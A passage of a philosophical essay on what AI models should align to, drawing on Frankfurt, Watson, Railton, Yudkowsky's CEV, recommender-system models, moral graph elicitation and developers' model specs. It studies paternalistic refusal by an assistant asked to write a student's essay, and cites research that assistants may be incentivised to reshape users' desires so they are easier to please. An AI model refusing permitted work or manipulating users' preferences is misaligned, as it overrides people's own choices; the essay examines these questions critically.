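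Lewis's theory also explains how values can motivate people. Even someone who doesn't desire a valuable thing will want to desire it if her circumstances are close enough to the ideal. But the theory ties values to human psychology. Lewis says it doesn't quite imply that different things would have been valuable if our dispositions had been different, but that it comes "too close for comfort". A natural law theorist would object more strongly, arguing that health would be good for us whatever our dispositions were.

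Nolan also questions whether Lewis's theory can account for duties. The theory explains only why we are motivated to pursue what is valuable, but Lewis didn't think that morality is only about producing as much value as possible. If the student refuses a finished essay because handing it in would be cheating, she may be respecting a rule rather than pursuing anything. Lewis could say that she wants to want to be honest, but that seems a roundabout description of someone who simply thinks she mustn't cheat.

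The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thought that what matters is how people judge their desires. In "Responsibility for Self", also in Watson's collection, he describes a "simple weigher" who puts off lunch so that she can swim first. She rejects an option only when it gets in the way of something she wants more. A "strong evaluator" also judges desires by their worth, as brave or cowardly, noble or base. If he resists the temptation to run away because running would be cowardly, resisting is part of being brave, rather than a way to save time or energy for another goal.

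Taylor's example is a man who overeats. He might diet because he thinks his appetite is degrading him, or because he worries that cake raises his cholesterol. If a pill removed every bad effect on his health, he would have no reason to diet if he had worried only about cholesterol, but he might still want to stop overeating if he found his appetite degrading.

The student might want to enjoy writing because good writers get better jobs, or because she thinks it is lazy to let a machine do her thinking. Her second-order desire is the same in either case, but an assistant would need to know which reason she has. If it could get her the better job without her writing a word, it would give her what she wanted in the first case and make things worse in the second.

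Taylor also denied that our values come from choosing them. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man in occupied France who must either stay with his ailing mother or join the Resistance, and thought he had to choose without any reason that could settle the matter. Taylor replied that if the young man's choices created these claims on him, he could end his dilemma by cancelling one of them. This is a good objection to the idea that things matter only because we decide to endorse them. It works less well against Lewis, who could say that the young man can't change his dispositions at will, so the dilemma would remain even if it came entirely from his psychology.

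### Why should the higher desire win?

*Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) makes the best-known objection to Frankfurt, which is that a second-order desire is still only a desire. Adding it to a conflict between desires doesn't explain why it should win. Someone could be a wanton about his second-order desires, not caring which of them prevails. If we say he cares because he has a third-order desire about them, we can ask the same question about that desire, and so on forever.

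Frankfurt anticipated the regress in his 1971 essay and replied that a person can stop it by identifying "decisively" with a desire. Someone who wholly wants to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work doesn't need to ask whether he wants to want that. Watson thought this was arbitrary, since refusing to consider a question doesn't answer it. He added that if decisive commitment is what matters, people could commit directly to a course of action, and the distinction between orders of desire would be unnecessary.

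In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt compared this commitment to checking a sum. Someone who gets the same answer twice can stop checking because she is confident she would get it again, not because she is tired. Likewise, she is wholehearted about a desire if she has no reservations and believes further thought wouldn't change her mind. This makes stopping less arbitrary. But a sum has a correct answer for her to be confident about, and Frankfurt doesn't say that desires have one.

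Frankfurt tried again in "The Faintest Passion" (1992), arguing that a person identifies with a desire when she is *satisfied* with it, meaning that she has no inclination to change it. Satisfaction isn't a further desire, so it doesn't start another regress. However, people can also lack that inclination because they have given up. The student who lost heart in the first week of term may now be satisfied, in this sense, with just wanting her essays done. Frankfurt required that satisfaction come from a person's appreciation of her own state of mind, which rules out someone who has never thought about it but doesn't clearly rule out someone who understands that she is discouraged and no longer minds.

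Watson's own solution was to separate desires from values. He describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any value in the act, not even a little that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and aims that she would put forward as part of a good and defensible life when she is calm and not deceiving herself. She acts freely to the extent that these values determine what she does.

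He also thinks that people usually ask what is worth doing, not which of their desires should move them. This seems right. The student is more likely to wonder whether learning to write is worthwhile than whether she wants to be moved by her desire to write. If she decides that it is worthwhile, she will wish she felt more like doing it, so her second-order desire results from her judgment. She can question any of her values, but only by relying on her other values, because nobody can set aside all of their values at once. This gives values an authority that a mere desire about a desire lacks.

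Watson's view has problems too. He acknowledges that a strong desire can temporarily distort what someone thinks worthwhile. People also act against their judgment without feeling that the desire they act on is alien to them, as when someone happily stays up playing cards while thinking she ought to be in bed. And if her values are her judgments about what is good, they can be false. A natural law theorist will then ask why an assistant should serve her opinion about her good rather than her good itself.

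### Endorsement that somebody else produced

In his introduction to the collection, Watson considers the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people from birth to like their place in it. They want what they have, and they may well want to want it. Watson thinks Frankfurt's distinctions help with compulsion but not with indoctrination, and he admits that his own theory has the same problem.

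Frankfurt accepted that if someone deliberately caused the willing addict's addiction, both of them could be fully responsible for his taking the drug. He compared them to two people who each flick a different switch for the same light at the same moment. This is a reasonable view of responsibility, but a poor guide to what is good for the addict or what others should do for him, because it would let a dealer cite the addict's approval as a reason to keep selling to him.

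A similar problem affects AI. Carroll and colleagues showed that an assistant can have an incentive to make people easier to please. It could do this by changing their second-order desires too. An assistant rewarded for satisfying endorsed desires might persuade the student that there is nothing wrong with never writing anything herself.

One repair is to ask whether a person would still approve of a desire if they knew how they came to have it. Gerald Dworkin and John Christman have defended versions of this test. It usually rules out desires implanted by a hypnotist, because most people would be angry to find out. It doesn't rule out desires produced by conditioning so thorough that people approve of the conditioning too. Nor can we reject every value that somebody else instilled, since we all got our earliest values from other people without being asked.

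Oppression can produce this kind of approval without a manipulator. Thomas Hill (1973) described a wife who always defers to her husband about where they live and which friends they see, and is proud to be that kind of wife. Her first- and second-order desires agree, so nothing is wrong by Frankfurt's account.

Sometimes only the higher-order desire is the product of oppression. Watson describes a man who believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil and prove that he is corrupt. Like the unwilling addict, he wants to be rid of them. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* notes that most people think there is no value in satisfying "alien" desires like these, which seem to come from outside the self. But if he is a gay man who learned as a child to be ashamed, he needs to get rid of the shame instead. An assistant that served his endorsed desires would help him suppress his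 healthy sexual desires.

Watson contrasts this man with someone who thinks sex is valuable but decides that celibacy would give him a more fulfilling life. Both men want their sexual desires not to move them. Yet it seems that we should respect the second man's decision in a way that we needn't respect the first man's shame. Orders of desire can't explain this difference. The better explanation is that the first man has a false belief about where his desires come from.

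People's higher-order desires can also conflict. The student may want to be someone who cares about writing and also someone who lives for her violin and doesn't care about essays. Frankfurt thinks that a person with an unresolved conflict like this may have no second-order volition, and that in severe cases it "destroys him as a person" by paralysing him or making him a bystander to his own actions. That seems exaggerated, since many people are torn between two careers for years and manage well. But he is right that such a person may have no settled view about which desire to act on. An assistant could help the student with both ambitions, or ask her which matters more this week, but it would be wrong to treat either one as what she really wants.

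### What she would want if she knew more

False beliefs cause some of these problems, so many philosophers appeal to informed preferences, the fourth target on Gabriel's list. Better information can also give people new desires. Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that someone who would love pineapple may have no desire for it because she has never tasted it.

Peter Railton developed an influential version in 1986. He imagines an advisor who is the person herself, but with full information, a perfect imagination and no mistakes in her reasoning. What is good for the person is what this advisor would want her to want, if the advisor were about to take her place. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. His advisor would know this, and would want him to want clear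 fluids instead.

The advisor has to give advice instead of setting an example, because a fully informed version of the student would already know everything about the French Revolution and would have no reason to study it. The relevant desire is what the informed version would want for the student who doesn't know it yet.

David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised serious objections to such accounts in the 1990s. The advisor has to know what each possible life is like for the person living it. Sobel pointed out that the experience of some lives depends on not knowing about others. Someone who grows up in an Amish community is unfamiliar with the alternatives, which is part of what that life is like, and an advisor who knows them all can't experience it that way. She could live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next, but she would eventually have to remember them all to compare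 them. She might also find ordinary life so limited that she wished her ordinary self dead, just as some people would rather die than live on with severe brain damage.

Rosati added that personality affects how a life appears to someone. A bold person and a timid one can know the same facts about mountaineering and respond differently. To appreciate every life, the advisor would need traits that no single person could combine. If she has only one set of traits, the student can reasonably ask why this stranger's opinion should count.

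These objections are strong against appeals to *full* information, but they hardly apply to Lonnie, who needs to know only one fact, or to a student who wants to know what she would lose by never writing an essay.

### Does idealising assume an answer?

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005), which Sobel sets out in detail, asks the more basic question of why a theory of value should correct people's desires at all. A fresh battery can make a watch more accurate because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch determined the time, a fresh battery would be no improvement. Similarly, Enoch thinks the natural reason to correct people's desires is that they are evidence of what is good, but someone who believes that desires *make* things good can't give that reason. It isn't enough that corrected desires give more plausible answers, because one could rig many different theories to do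 that. Enoch exempts from this objection theories that openly set out to revise our ordinary idea of value.

Sobel replies with the example of testing which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have her clear her palate between flavours and would vary the order, so that she responds to the ice cream rather than to a lingering taste of toothpaste. These precautions make sense even if the best flavour for her is just the one she likes most. In the same way, we can inform a person's desires so that they respond to what her options are really like. Sobel also points out that nobody who wanted to rig the answers would choose an advisor whose wishes are so hard to discover.

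This seems a good answer when the correction consists of information about the options, but some idealisations go much further. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed giving a future superintelligent AI the goal of working out what we would wish for if we had more knowledge and quicker minds, "were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would make this prediction for humanity as a whole and look for desires that converge.

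The condition about the people we wished we were brings second-order desires, and their problems, into the idealisation. If the AI first imagines the man who is ashamed of his sexuality knowing more, he may lose his false belief about the devil, and then he won't wish to be different. If it first imagines him as the man he wishes he were, his sexual desires disappear, and learning the truth afterwards might not bring them back. The result could depend on which correction comes first, and he has probably never thought about which order he would prefer.

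This partly supports the charge by some Thomists that idealised preferences are circular, because someone needs a standard of the good to decide which changes are improvements. Smith (1989) openly accepts such a standard. He holds that an act is right if a person would want to do it after deliberating by principles of reason that correspond to moral principles, such as one of limited altruism. Yudkowsky wants to avoid relying on such a standard. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he says an AI's designers should not give it their own values. They should instead specify a process that combines the views people would reach after reflection and finds what has the most coherent support among them.

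A process can certainly be fair without assuming an answer, as the ice-cream test is. But the conditions that people propose differ in how far this is true of them:

| Condition | Could developers apply it without deciding what is good? |
|---|---|
| True beliefs about the options | Mostly, though they have to decide which facts are relevant |
| Full imaginative acquaintance | Partly. Vividly picturing digestion could put someone off dinner with friends, and they must decide whether that is insight or distraction |
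| Faster thinking | Mostly, though they have to decide when she has thought enough |
| Being more the person she wishes she were | Yes, but it preserves whatever shame or indoctrination shaped the wish |
| Having grown up farther together | Hardly. People mature differently in a monastery, a university and an army |
| Deliberating by principles that match moral ones | No |

So the circularity objection works against conditions about maturity, but not against corrections of factual errors. A defender of Yudkowsky's proposal could reply that people would also choose, on reflection, which kind of maturing should count. But the AI needs an initial idea of reflection to work out what they would choose, and different initial ideas may lead to different answers.

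How far the correction goes also matters. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* describes Yudkowsky's idea of *distance*, which measures how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person who supposedly has it. In his example of a very short distance, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and he asks for the wrong box. Nobody needs to decide on Fred's behalf, because someone can tell him where the diamond is and let him choose again. At a great enough distance, Fred wouldn't understand the extrapolated wish at all and would have to take the AI's word that it was his.

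## Learning what people endorse

Fred only had to hear where the diamond was before choosing again. Similarly, the student's assistant can often tell her what she loses when it writes her essays, then ask what she wants. But people rarely stop to answer such questions, and their answers change with their mood and the wording. There is much more data on their behaviour, which makes it tempting to infer what they want to want from that instead.

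### What clicks leave out

The philosopher Étienne Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that this can't work for recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts or videos to show someone next. They rank items mainly by predicting how a user will react. Brown reproduces a simplified formula, in which P means probability:

score = P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × expected viewing time − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait).

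The deductions reflect the platform's view of what is bad. The formula has no term for whether the user wants to be someone who watches this sort of thing.

In Brown's example, someone scrolls past one video and stops at another for twelve seconds. She may have enjoyed it or hated it, or she may think such videos are a waste of time but find them hard to ignore, or perhaps her spouse was talking to her. In every case, the system records twelve seconds and shows her more videos like it. Brown concludes that recommenders set people's behaviour against their second-order desires "by design", whether or not the company means to exploit anyone.

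The example supports a weaker conclusion. Over hundreds of videos, the interruptions by her spouse would average out. It is harder to identify someone who disapproves of the videos but stops for them every time. Still, she may do other things that a contented viewer wouldn't, like deleting the app and reinstalling it two days later. Brown sometimes writes that behavioural signals correlate poorly with second-order desires, and sometimes that nobody can infer those desires from such signals. The first claim is plausible for clicks and viewing time, but the second would have to hold for every kind of behaviour.

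### An impulsive self and a deliberate one

Suppose a party guest finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host could refill it, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model in which each person contains two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and goes on to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it. "System 2" thinks ahead and decides whether to open a platform's app, and whether to stop when system 1 has lost interest. The platform is trying to benefit its users, but it can observe only how long they stay.

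Suppose the student watches short videos in the evening. Four numbers describe her visits:

- **v** is what a video is worth to her deliberate self while she still wants to watch.
- **W** is what she would get from doing something else with that time.
- **q** is the chance, after each video, that she still wants another.
- **p** is the chance that a video pulls her into the next one on impulse.

On average she wants 1/(1 − q) videos. After that she gets nothing out of them, but impulse carries her through another p/(1 − p). Therefore

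videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

With v = 3, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0, she watches five videos and gains 10. The table shows what happens if the platform then changes the videos.

| Change | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 |
| They hold her interest for longer (q = 13/14) | 14 | 28 |
| They become more compulsive (p = 0.9) | 14 | 1 |
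| They are padded out (q = 0.9, v = 1.5) | 10 | 5 |

The platform can't tell the second row from the third by the length of her visits. If it keeps making the videos more compulsive, she watches more of them, up to 15. Once p passes 10/11, her deliberate self expects opening the app to leave her worse off, and she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only compulsiveness varies, the setting that maximises viewing leaves the user with no net benefit. The last row shows that people can also keep watching for reasons other than impulse, such as when a tutorial takes ten videos to explain what one could have explained.

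A small amount of other evidence can help. If the student watched 14 videos but says she meant to watch five, the nine extra videos imply that p is 0.9. The platform could also ask people how worthwhile each visit was. If their answers get worse as visits get longer, impulse is probably outlasting interest. Longer visits by fewer people are another warning sign. A user leaving as soon as the app suggests a break is also a warning sign, because the break gives her deliberate self a chance to decide.

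Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend minimising regretted viewing, since someone who never opens the app has no viewing to regret. Enjoyable things are often hard to stop. If videos that were more compulsive were also better, so that v = 3 + p, the student would do best with p at about 0.55. She would watch 1.2 videos too many on average, but gain 11.5 instead of 10.

### Does the model escape Brown's argument?

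Behaviour can reveal something about people's second-order desires, even if the signals that recommenders mostly use today don't. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a platform can't tell what users want from their behaviour during a visit alone. But coming back, leaving at a break and asking for breaks are also behaviour, and are evidence of whether users want their impulses to guide what they do.

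The model does this by assuming that system 2's preferences are the person's "actual" preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer needs some normative assumption like this. The assumption is sensible for potato chips but bad for the man who is ashamed of his sexuality. His shame is deliberate and his desire is spontaneous, so the model would count the preferences that come from his shame as his "actual" ones.

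The model also leaves out second-order desires that have nothing to do with self-control. Suppose the student calmly decides each evening to watch five gossip videos, watches exactly five, and wishes she didn't care about gossip. Her p is zero, so the model identifies no problem, and Brown's argument still holds in this case. The model also assumes that users don't change, so if the app gradually taught her to want 14 videos, the model would count all 14 as beneficial.

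### Limits set in advance and questions asked afterwards

The student could decide for herself which of her choices are impulsive. On Sunday she might tell the assistant to coach her on weeknights, even if she then asks for a finished essay. People do use such limits. Brown reports that in the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 78% of participants set binding limits on their phone use and kept using them into the final weeks, though nobody paid them to. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day.

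A limit she sets is better evidence than an inference from her viewing habits, because she knows about it and chose it for a reason. But she can't foresee everything, such as the night she spends at the hospital with her brother. She may also have set the limit in a moment of guilt after a bad mark. If she sets no limit, we learn very little, because she may be happy with her evenings or may never have found the setting. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking at the trend across many users. If more of them ask for breaks as a platform increases viewing time, the extra viewing is probably making users worse off.

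People who are asked afterwards whether their time was well spent can answer with hindsight. The student may be relieved to have an essay at midnight and annoyed about it in the exam. Such surveys produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to find out where clicks are trustworthy. A later survey gives the student more time to see the consequences, but makes it harder to trace her answer to any one reply.

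Training on these answers would also bring back the incentive Carroll and colleagues described, which is to make her easier to please. If she has lost heart by June, she may say the essays were a great help. Comparing this answer with what she hoped for in September would show developers that she had changed, but they would still have to decide whether the change was for the worse.

### Asking directly

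Most of Brown's remedies involve asking people what they want. Platforms could run more surveys, or let users choose among feeds that outside organisations have ranked. A more ambitious option is a conversational recommender, which a user could tell to show her less gossip. Brown acknowledges that many people ignore the controls they already have, but points out that this evidence comes from weak controls, like a button for seeing fewer posts of a certain kind.

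The student has already told her assistant that she wants to enjoy writing, but that didn't settle what it should do tonight. A narrower question would help more, such as whether she wants coaching on weeknights unless she has a deadline. She can answer that without describing her ideal self, and she can see what her answer will lead to.

Asking people what they want can also create the desire it was supposed to discover. Brown imagines a lawyer who realises that she would rather be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. This may be good, but it gives the questioner some influence over the answer. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) warns that after a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to tell what users would have said unprompted from suggestions they merely accepted.

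People also discover what they want by coming across things they would never have requested. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending shows and music with lesbian or bisexual themes. She might not have realised this if she had seen only what she requested. But recommendations can also mislead people. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who is shown a lot of conservative religious posts because of where she lives. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative and distances herself from her family.

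Brown therefore wants recommenders to provide explanations as well as follow instructions. Telling Farah that "users like you" enjoyed a post would be useless unless she also knew how those users were like her. The request is sensible, but Brown admits that nobody can yet explain the most complex recommenders well.

### From an interview to a moral graph

People often answer questions about their values with slogans when the subject is controversial. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) designed a process called *moral graph elicitation* to get past the slogans. Unlike Yudkowsky, they ask people rather than predict their wishes, and they record the answers in a form that anyone can inspect.

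They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when she chooses, if she thinks that paying attention to them is part of living well. Suppose you are picking a restaurant for dinner with a close friend. You check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a real conversation, but only the second consideration reflects a value. This definition builds on Taylor's account of how people judge the worth of their desires. The process has four steps:

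1. **Interview.** A participant picks one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl wants advice about having an abortion, a parent wants a 10-year-old to do his homework instead of sitting at his computer, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. GPT-4 asks what the chatbot should consider. If the participant replies with a slogan, it may ask what good the slogan protects, or what someone she admires would pay attention to.
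2. **Value card.** GPT-4 turns her answers into a card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to, which she can edit. Two people who value "honesty" may get different cards, one about phrasing things precisely and the other about saying what feels true even when it is hard.
3. **Judgement of wisdom.** GPT-4 writes stories in which an imaginary person moves from one value to another in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. The participant reads three and says whether each person became wiser.
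4. **Graph.** If a majority think value A is wiser than value B in a context, an arrow runs from B to A. The PageRank algorithm, which Google first used to rank web pages, then scores the values. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other values that score highly.

Here, value A is "wiser" than value B for someone in a given context if she no longer needs B there once she has learned to choose by A. A may clarify what was important about B, or balance B against something else that matters.

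### What 500 Americans made of it

The researchers tried this with 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. Some began with statements like "Abortion is murder", but 97% ended up with a value card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. One arrow records the judgement that helping users articulate their own understanding is wiser than giving them a list of viewpoints.

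Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented. The researchers also showed participants their own value placed between one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought the placement was fair. Participants rated the process above an alternative in which people vote on one another's suggested rules for an AI. That method had produced rules like "The AI should be fun", which give a model very little guidance.

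People on both sides of the abortion debate were satisfied with the result, which is impressive, but the evidence that they agree about wisdom is weaker. GPT-4 chose which changes of value to propose and was instructed to make them look like plausible gains in wisdom. Participants may partly have been agreeing that the stories about these changes were well written. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias. They could test for it by giving other participants stories in which people's values change in the opposite direction.

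They found only one small cycle, where following the arrows leads back to the starting value. But people had few opportunities to contradict one another, because 85 values form 3,570 pairs and 100 arrows can connect fewer than 3% of them.

They also looked for signs that the graph gives weight to experience without anyone appointing experts. In 60 interviews, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these interviews, "Informed Autonomy", came up in about 13 (22%). As more arrows came in, it rose to the top of the PageRank scores, while its rank by direct votes slipped slightly. This is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

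### An order of values, not of goods

The moral graph orders values in a different sense from McInerny's ranking of goods. An arrow compares two ways of paying attention in one context, so it can't establish that knowledge outranks friendship. The same value might be wise for someone in distress and unhelpful in a classroom. The order is also incomplete, because the researchers left out conflicts they couldn't resolve, about 4% of the time. Finnis could accept most of this, because learning to choose better among goods is part of what he calls practical reasonableness and doesn't require ranking the goods themselves.

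PageRank removes some of this restraint because it scores every value in a context, even if nobody compared it directly with its rivals. If people think A is wiser than B, and D is wiser than A, the algorithm treats this as support for D over B. That often makes sense, but D might leave out something B got right.

The process also asks participants what a chatbot should consider when it answers a stranger, rather than what they themselves want to want. Their answers are therefore closer to Watson's idea of a value than to Frankfurt's second-order volition. The answers about the boy and his homework might help developers decide how an assistant should generally treat reluctant students, but developers can't learn from them whether our student hopes to enjoy writing, or how much that matters to her this week.

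The researchers also did not train a model on the graph. They suggest finding the highest-scoring value for each context and having people, or another model, rate replies by how well they follow it. This would produce another reward model, but its ratings would come with a stated reason. If the assistant coached the student when it should have helped with a deadline, developers could look up the value behind that choice and who had supported it.

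### Thick models of value

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman also co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*, which places the moral graph in a wider research programme. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems, and the institutions around them, to use *thick models of value*. These are structured representations that restrict what can count as a value without specifying which values people should have, much as a grammar restricts what counts as a sentence without specifying what people should say.

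They criticise preference rankings for mixing values with impulses, social pressure and addiction, and for leaving out people's reasons. They also object that plain text can express reasons but allows slogans and vague phrases too. A thick model might admit only considerations that someone sees as part of living well, or require that a value come from experience of real moral situations. It might also check that a value holds up from many points of view, or that a new value improves on the old one in the person's own judgement.

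One proposed use is a *value-stewardship agent*, an assistant that helps people remember what matters to them. If a user says she wants to live healthily, it would find out whether she means enjoying physical activity or improving her medical test results. For our student, it might record that she loves getting a paragraph right, and look for a way to meet her deadline while leaving her at least one paragraph to write herself.

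Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", and its main working example comes from some of the same people. Restricting the form of a value can't guarantee that the value is good. The man who is ashamed of his sexuality could sincerely see resisting temptation as part of living well, and his card would pass. Requiring new values to improve on old ones might help him if he came to see that self-acceptance kept what mattered in his old ideal. But he would have to see this for himself, or the system would be imposing a value on him.

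The category of thick models is also broad. It includes work by London and Heidari, who define well-being by what people are able to do and be. Their definition is closer to an objective list than to endorsement. So a developer who adopts thick models still has to choose an alignment target.

### The documents that govern ChatGPT and Claude

Edelman and colleagues class OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's method of training models on a written constitution as examples of expressing values in plain text. They describe a student who asks a model for the answers to a take-home exam. An instruction to "be helpful" doesn't determine whether the model should give her the answers, refuse so that she learns, or explain the concepts.

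This criticism is only partly fair to OpenAI, whose document includes worked examples as well as its order of authority. That order settles whose instruction wins, but not what is good for the student. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company accepts that its default settings "will not work for all users and contexts" and allows users or developers to change them. Some of its commitments rely on different targets:

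| What OpenAI wants | Target it relies on |
|---|---|
| Models adjust tone and style to hints in the conversation | Revealed preference |
| Models stay truthful and objective unless the user explicitly asks for something else | The good of knowledge by default, then her stated wish |
| OpenAI optimises replies for user benefit, not wasted time on its site | Her good, which any of the three theories could define |
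| Users under 18 get additional safeguards | Her safety, whatever she prefers |

The second row contains something like a test of endorsement. OpenAI doesn't want a model's factual standards to drift with the mood of a conversation, so a user who wants a different stance has to ask for it openly. This protects users from changes they never noticed, but an explicit request can still be impulsive, like the student's request for an essay at 11 p.m.

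The commitment about wasted time also offers little protection against unhealthy reliance. A lonely person might chat for hours, but the student can get a finished essay in two minutes, so she could become completely dependent on the assistant while spending little time on it.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. In a Fortune report, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, Nolan (2026) describes it as a move away from training the model to follow a simple list. Anthropic explains its reasons in the document because it thinks this is more likely to "cultivate good values" in the model. That aim is compatible with all three targets, since an assistant with good values might respect the student's request, remind her of what she hopes to become, or care most about whether she learns. The choice depends largely on the model's judgement, as it does on a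 person's in Aquinas's account of prudence.

There is some evidence that models follow these documents, but it is limited. OpenAI says that its released models don't yet fully match its Model Spec, which it writes to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead. It tests the models on a few scenarios for each requirement and reports that newer ones comply better, although a little of the improvement comes from judging older models by more recent rules. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude's replies "might not always adhere" to the constitution. Its study of disempowerment can't show whether the new constitution helps, because the conversations it covered took place earlier.

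Scenario tests can show whether a model gives the kind of reply its developer wants, but not whether users are glad of it later. To find that out, someone would have to record what students hope for in September, give some of them an assistant that follows the document and others one that doesn't, and ask them all again in June.

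## Paternalism and disagreement about the good

If somebody ran that trial and the students whose assistant coached them were happier in June than those who got finished essays, developers would have good evidence about what helps students like ours. They still wouldn't know whether an assistant may refuse to write an essay for a student who wants one tonight, or whether a company may build that refusal into a product that millions of people use.

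The refusal raises the question of whether a system may steer a user towards her own good. Building it into a product raises a second question, about who may choose the goods that systems steer everyone towards. Either question can arise without the other. If the student tells her assistant on Sunday to coach her all week, it steers her, but nobody else has chosen a good for her. A company that trains its assistant to teach history well and music badly has chosen between goods for all its users, even if the assistant does whatever they ask.

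### Four replies to the same request

When the student asks for an essay at 11 p.m., the assistant could write it without comment. It could write the essay and mention that she won't learn much history this way. It could offer coaching first, then write the essay if she still wants it. Or it could refuse and offer only coaching.

| Reply | If the target is her choices | If it is the desires she endorses | If it is the good of knowledge |
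|---|---|---|---|
| Write the essay | Right on most nights | Allowed, unless she has asked for coaching in advance | Allowed, if the aim isn't to keep her ignorant |
| Write it and mention the cost | Allowed if she doesn't mind hearing it | Allowed, because it lets her compare tonight's choice with her hopes | Allowed, and she learns something true |
| Offer coaching first | Right when she is likely to accept | Allowed | Allowed |
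| Refuse | Wrong | Allowed only if she set that rule herself | There is a reason to refuse, but no permission yet |

Mentioning the drawback is easy to justify the first time, because she may not have thought about it. By the tenth night she knows, and the reminder is just nagging. A soft paternalist would stop once she understood. Her understanding gives no reason to stop to a developer who cares only about how much she learns, since another reminder might still work. A developer who goes by her ratings would stop as soon as the reminders annoyed her, which could be before she understood.

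If the assistant offers coaching first, she is free to decline, but judging by her past choices, she would have to do so most nights. The assistant could make the offer less tiresome by skipping it when she mentions a deadline.

Whether a refusal is paternalistic depends on the reason for it. If the assistant refuses to write the student's history essay because handing it in would deceive her teacher and be unfair to her classmates, it is protecting other people. A school could defend a rule against handing in such essays without taking a view on whether history will improve her life. But this reason does not apply if she only wants to read the essay. A refusal is paternalistic if nobody else is affected and the assistant's only reason is that she would learn more without the essay.

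### From a good to a right to impose it

The assistant might have no right to refuse in that last case, even if knowledge is good for the student and she will get more of it if the assistant refuses. A doctor may know that an operation would add ten years to a patient's life, but most people think she must not operate if he understands this and says no. They accept that health is good for him but think the decision is his.

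Even with a theory of what is good for someone, we need a further argument to show who may act on it against her wishes. Preferentists need that argument too. If an assistant aims to satisfy as many of a student's preferences as possible over her whole life, it could refuse to write tonight's essay for her because becoming a better writer would get her more of what she wants later.

Force promotes some goods better than others. A vaccine protects someone who didn't want it, and a resentful student can still learn some dates. But nobody can force a person into friendship, because someone who visits her friend only to avoid a punishment isn't acting for the friend's sake. Finnis also counts using one's own intelligence to run one's life as a basic good. An assistant that made a student's decisions for her would obstruct this good to promote another, so a natural law theorist has a reason for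 restraint within his own theory. This reason doesn't rule out all interference, since someone who is stopped from making one foolish choice can still make the other decisions in her life.

### What the law should leave alone

Aquinas was confident he knew what was good for people, yet he thought rulers should tolerate a lot of bad behaviour. In *Whether it belongs to the human law to repress all vices* (CCEL), an article of Question 96, he argues that laws should suit the people who live under them. Someone who lacks a virtue can't do what a virtuous person can, just as a child can't do what an adult can, and most people are far from perfectly virtuous. The law should therefore forbid only the more serious vices, which most people can avoid, and mainly those that hurt others, such as murder and theft, because society couldn't survive if it allowed them.

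Aquinas argues that although lawmakers want citizens to be virtuous, the law should lead them to virtue gradually instead of forbidding every vice. If it demands too much too soon, they will come to despise it and behave even worse. The student could react the same way to an assistant that always refuses. She could switch to one that writes the whole essay and never mentions coaching, and then she would lose even the coaching she used to choose two nights in ten.

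Aquinas's argument is mostly about what works, so it permits more interference with people who can bear it. An assistant could follow his advice by leaving the student one more paragraph to write each month, but it would still be manipulating her if it didn't tell her what it was doing.

Finnis (1998), in *Public Good*, attributes a firmer limit to Aquinas. He distinguishes laws that are merely unwise from laws that a government has no authority to make. In several passages Aquinas says that the purpose of human law, unlike that of God's law, is justice and peace between citizens, and that human law should deal only with outward acts that affect these. The law can punish a soldier for deserting out of cowardice, because other people depend on him, but it can't require everyone to be brave in all parts of life. On this reading, government helps individuals and families to live well without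 taking over their decisions. Finnis finds the result hard to distinguish from Mill's view that society may restrain people only to prevent harm to others.

Aquinas also says, in his short book on kingship, that a king should use punishments and rewards to lead his subjects to virtue. Finnis argues that in context this covers only the virtues that public life needs, such as willingness to do one's civic duties. Grisez, his ally on most questions, thought Aquinas wanted the state to promote virtue in general. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aquinas’ Moral, Political, and Legal Philosophy*, Finnis acknowledges that scholars often dispute his reading. He also reports that Aquinas compared teaching heresy to counterfeiting money and thought the state could rightly execute people for it. So even if Finnis is right about private vices, Aquinas left people much less freedom than Mill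 did.

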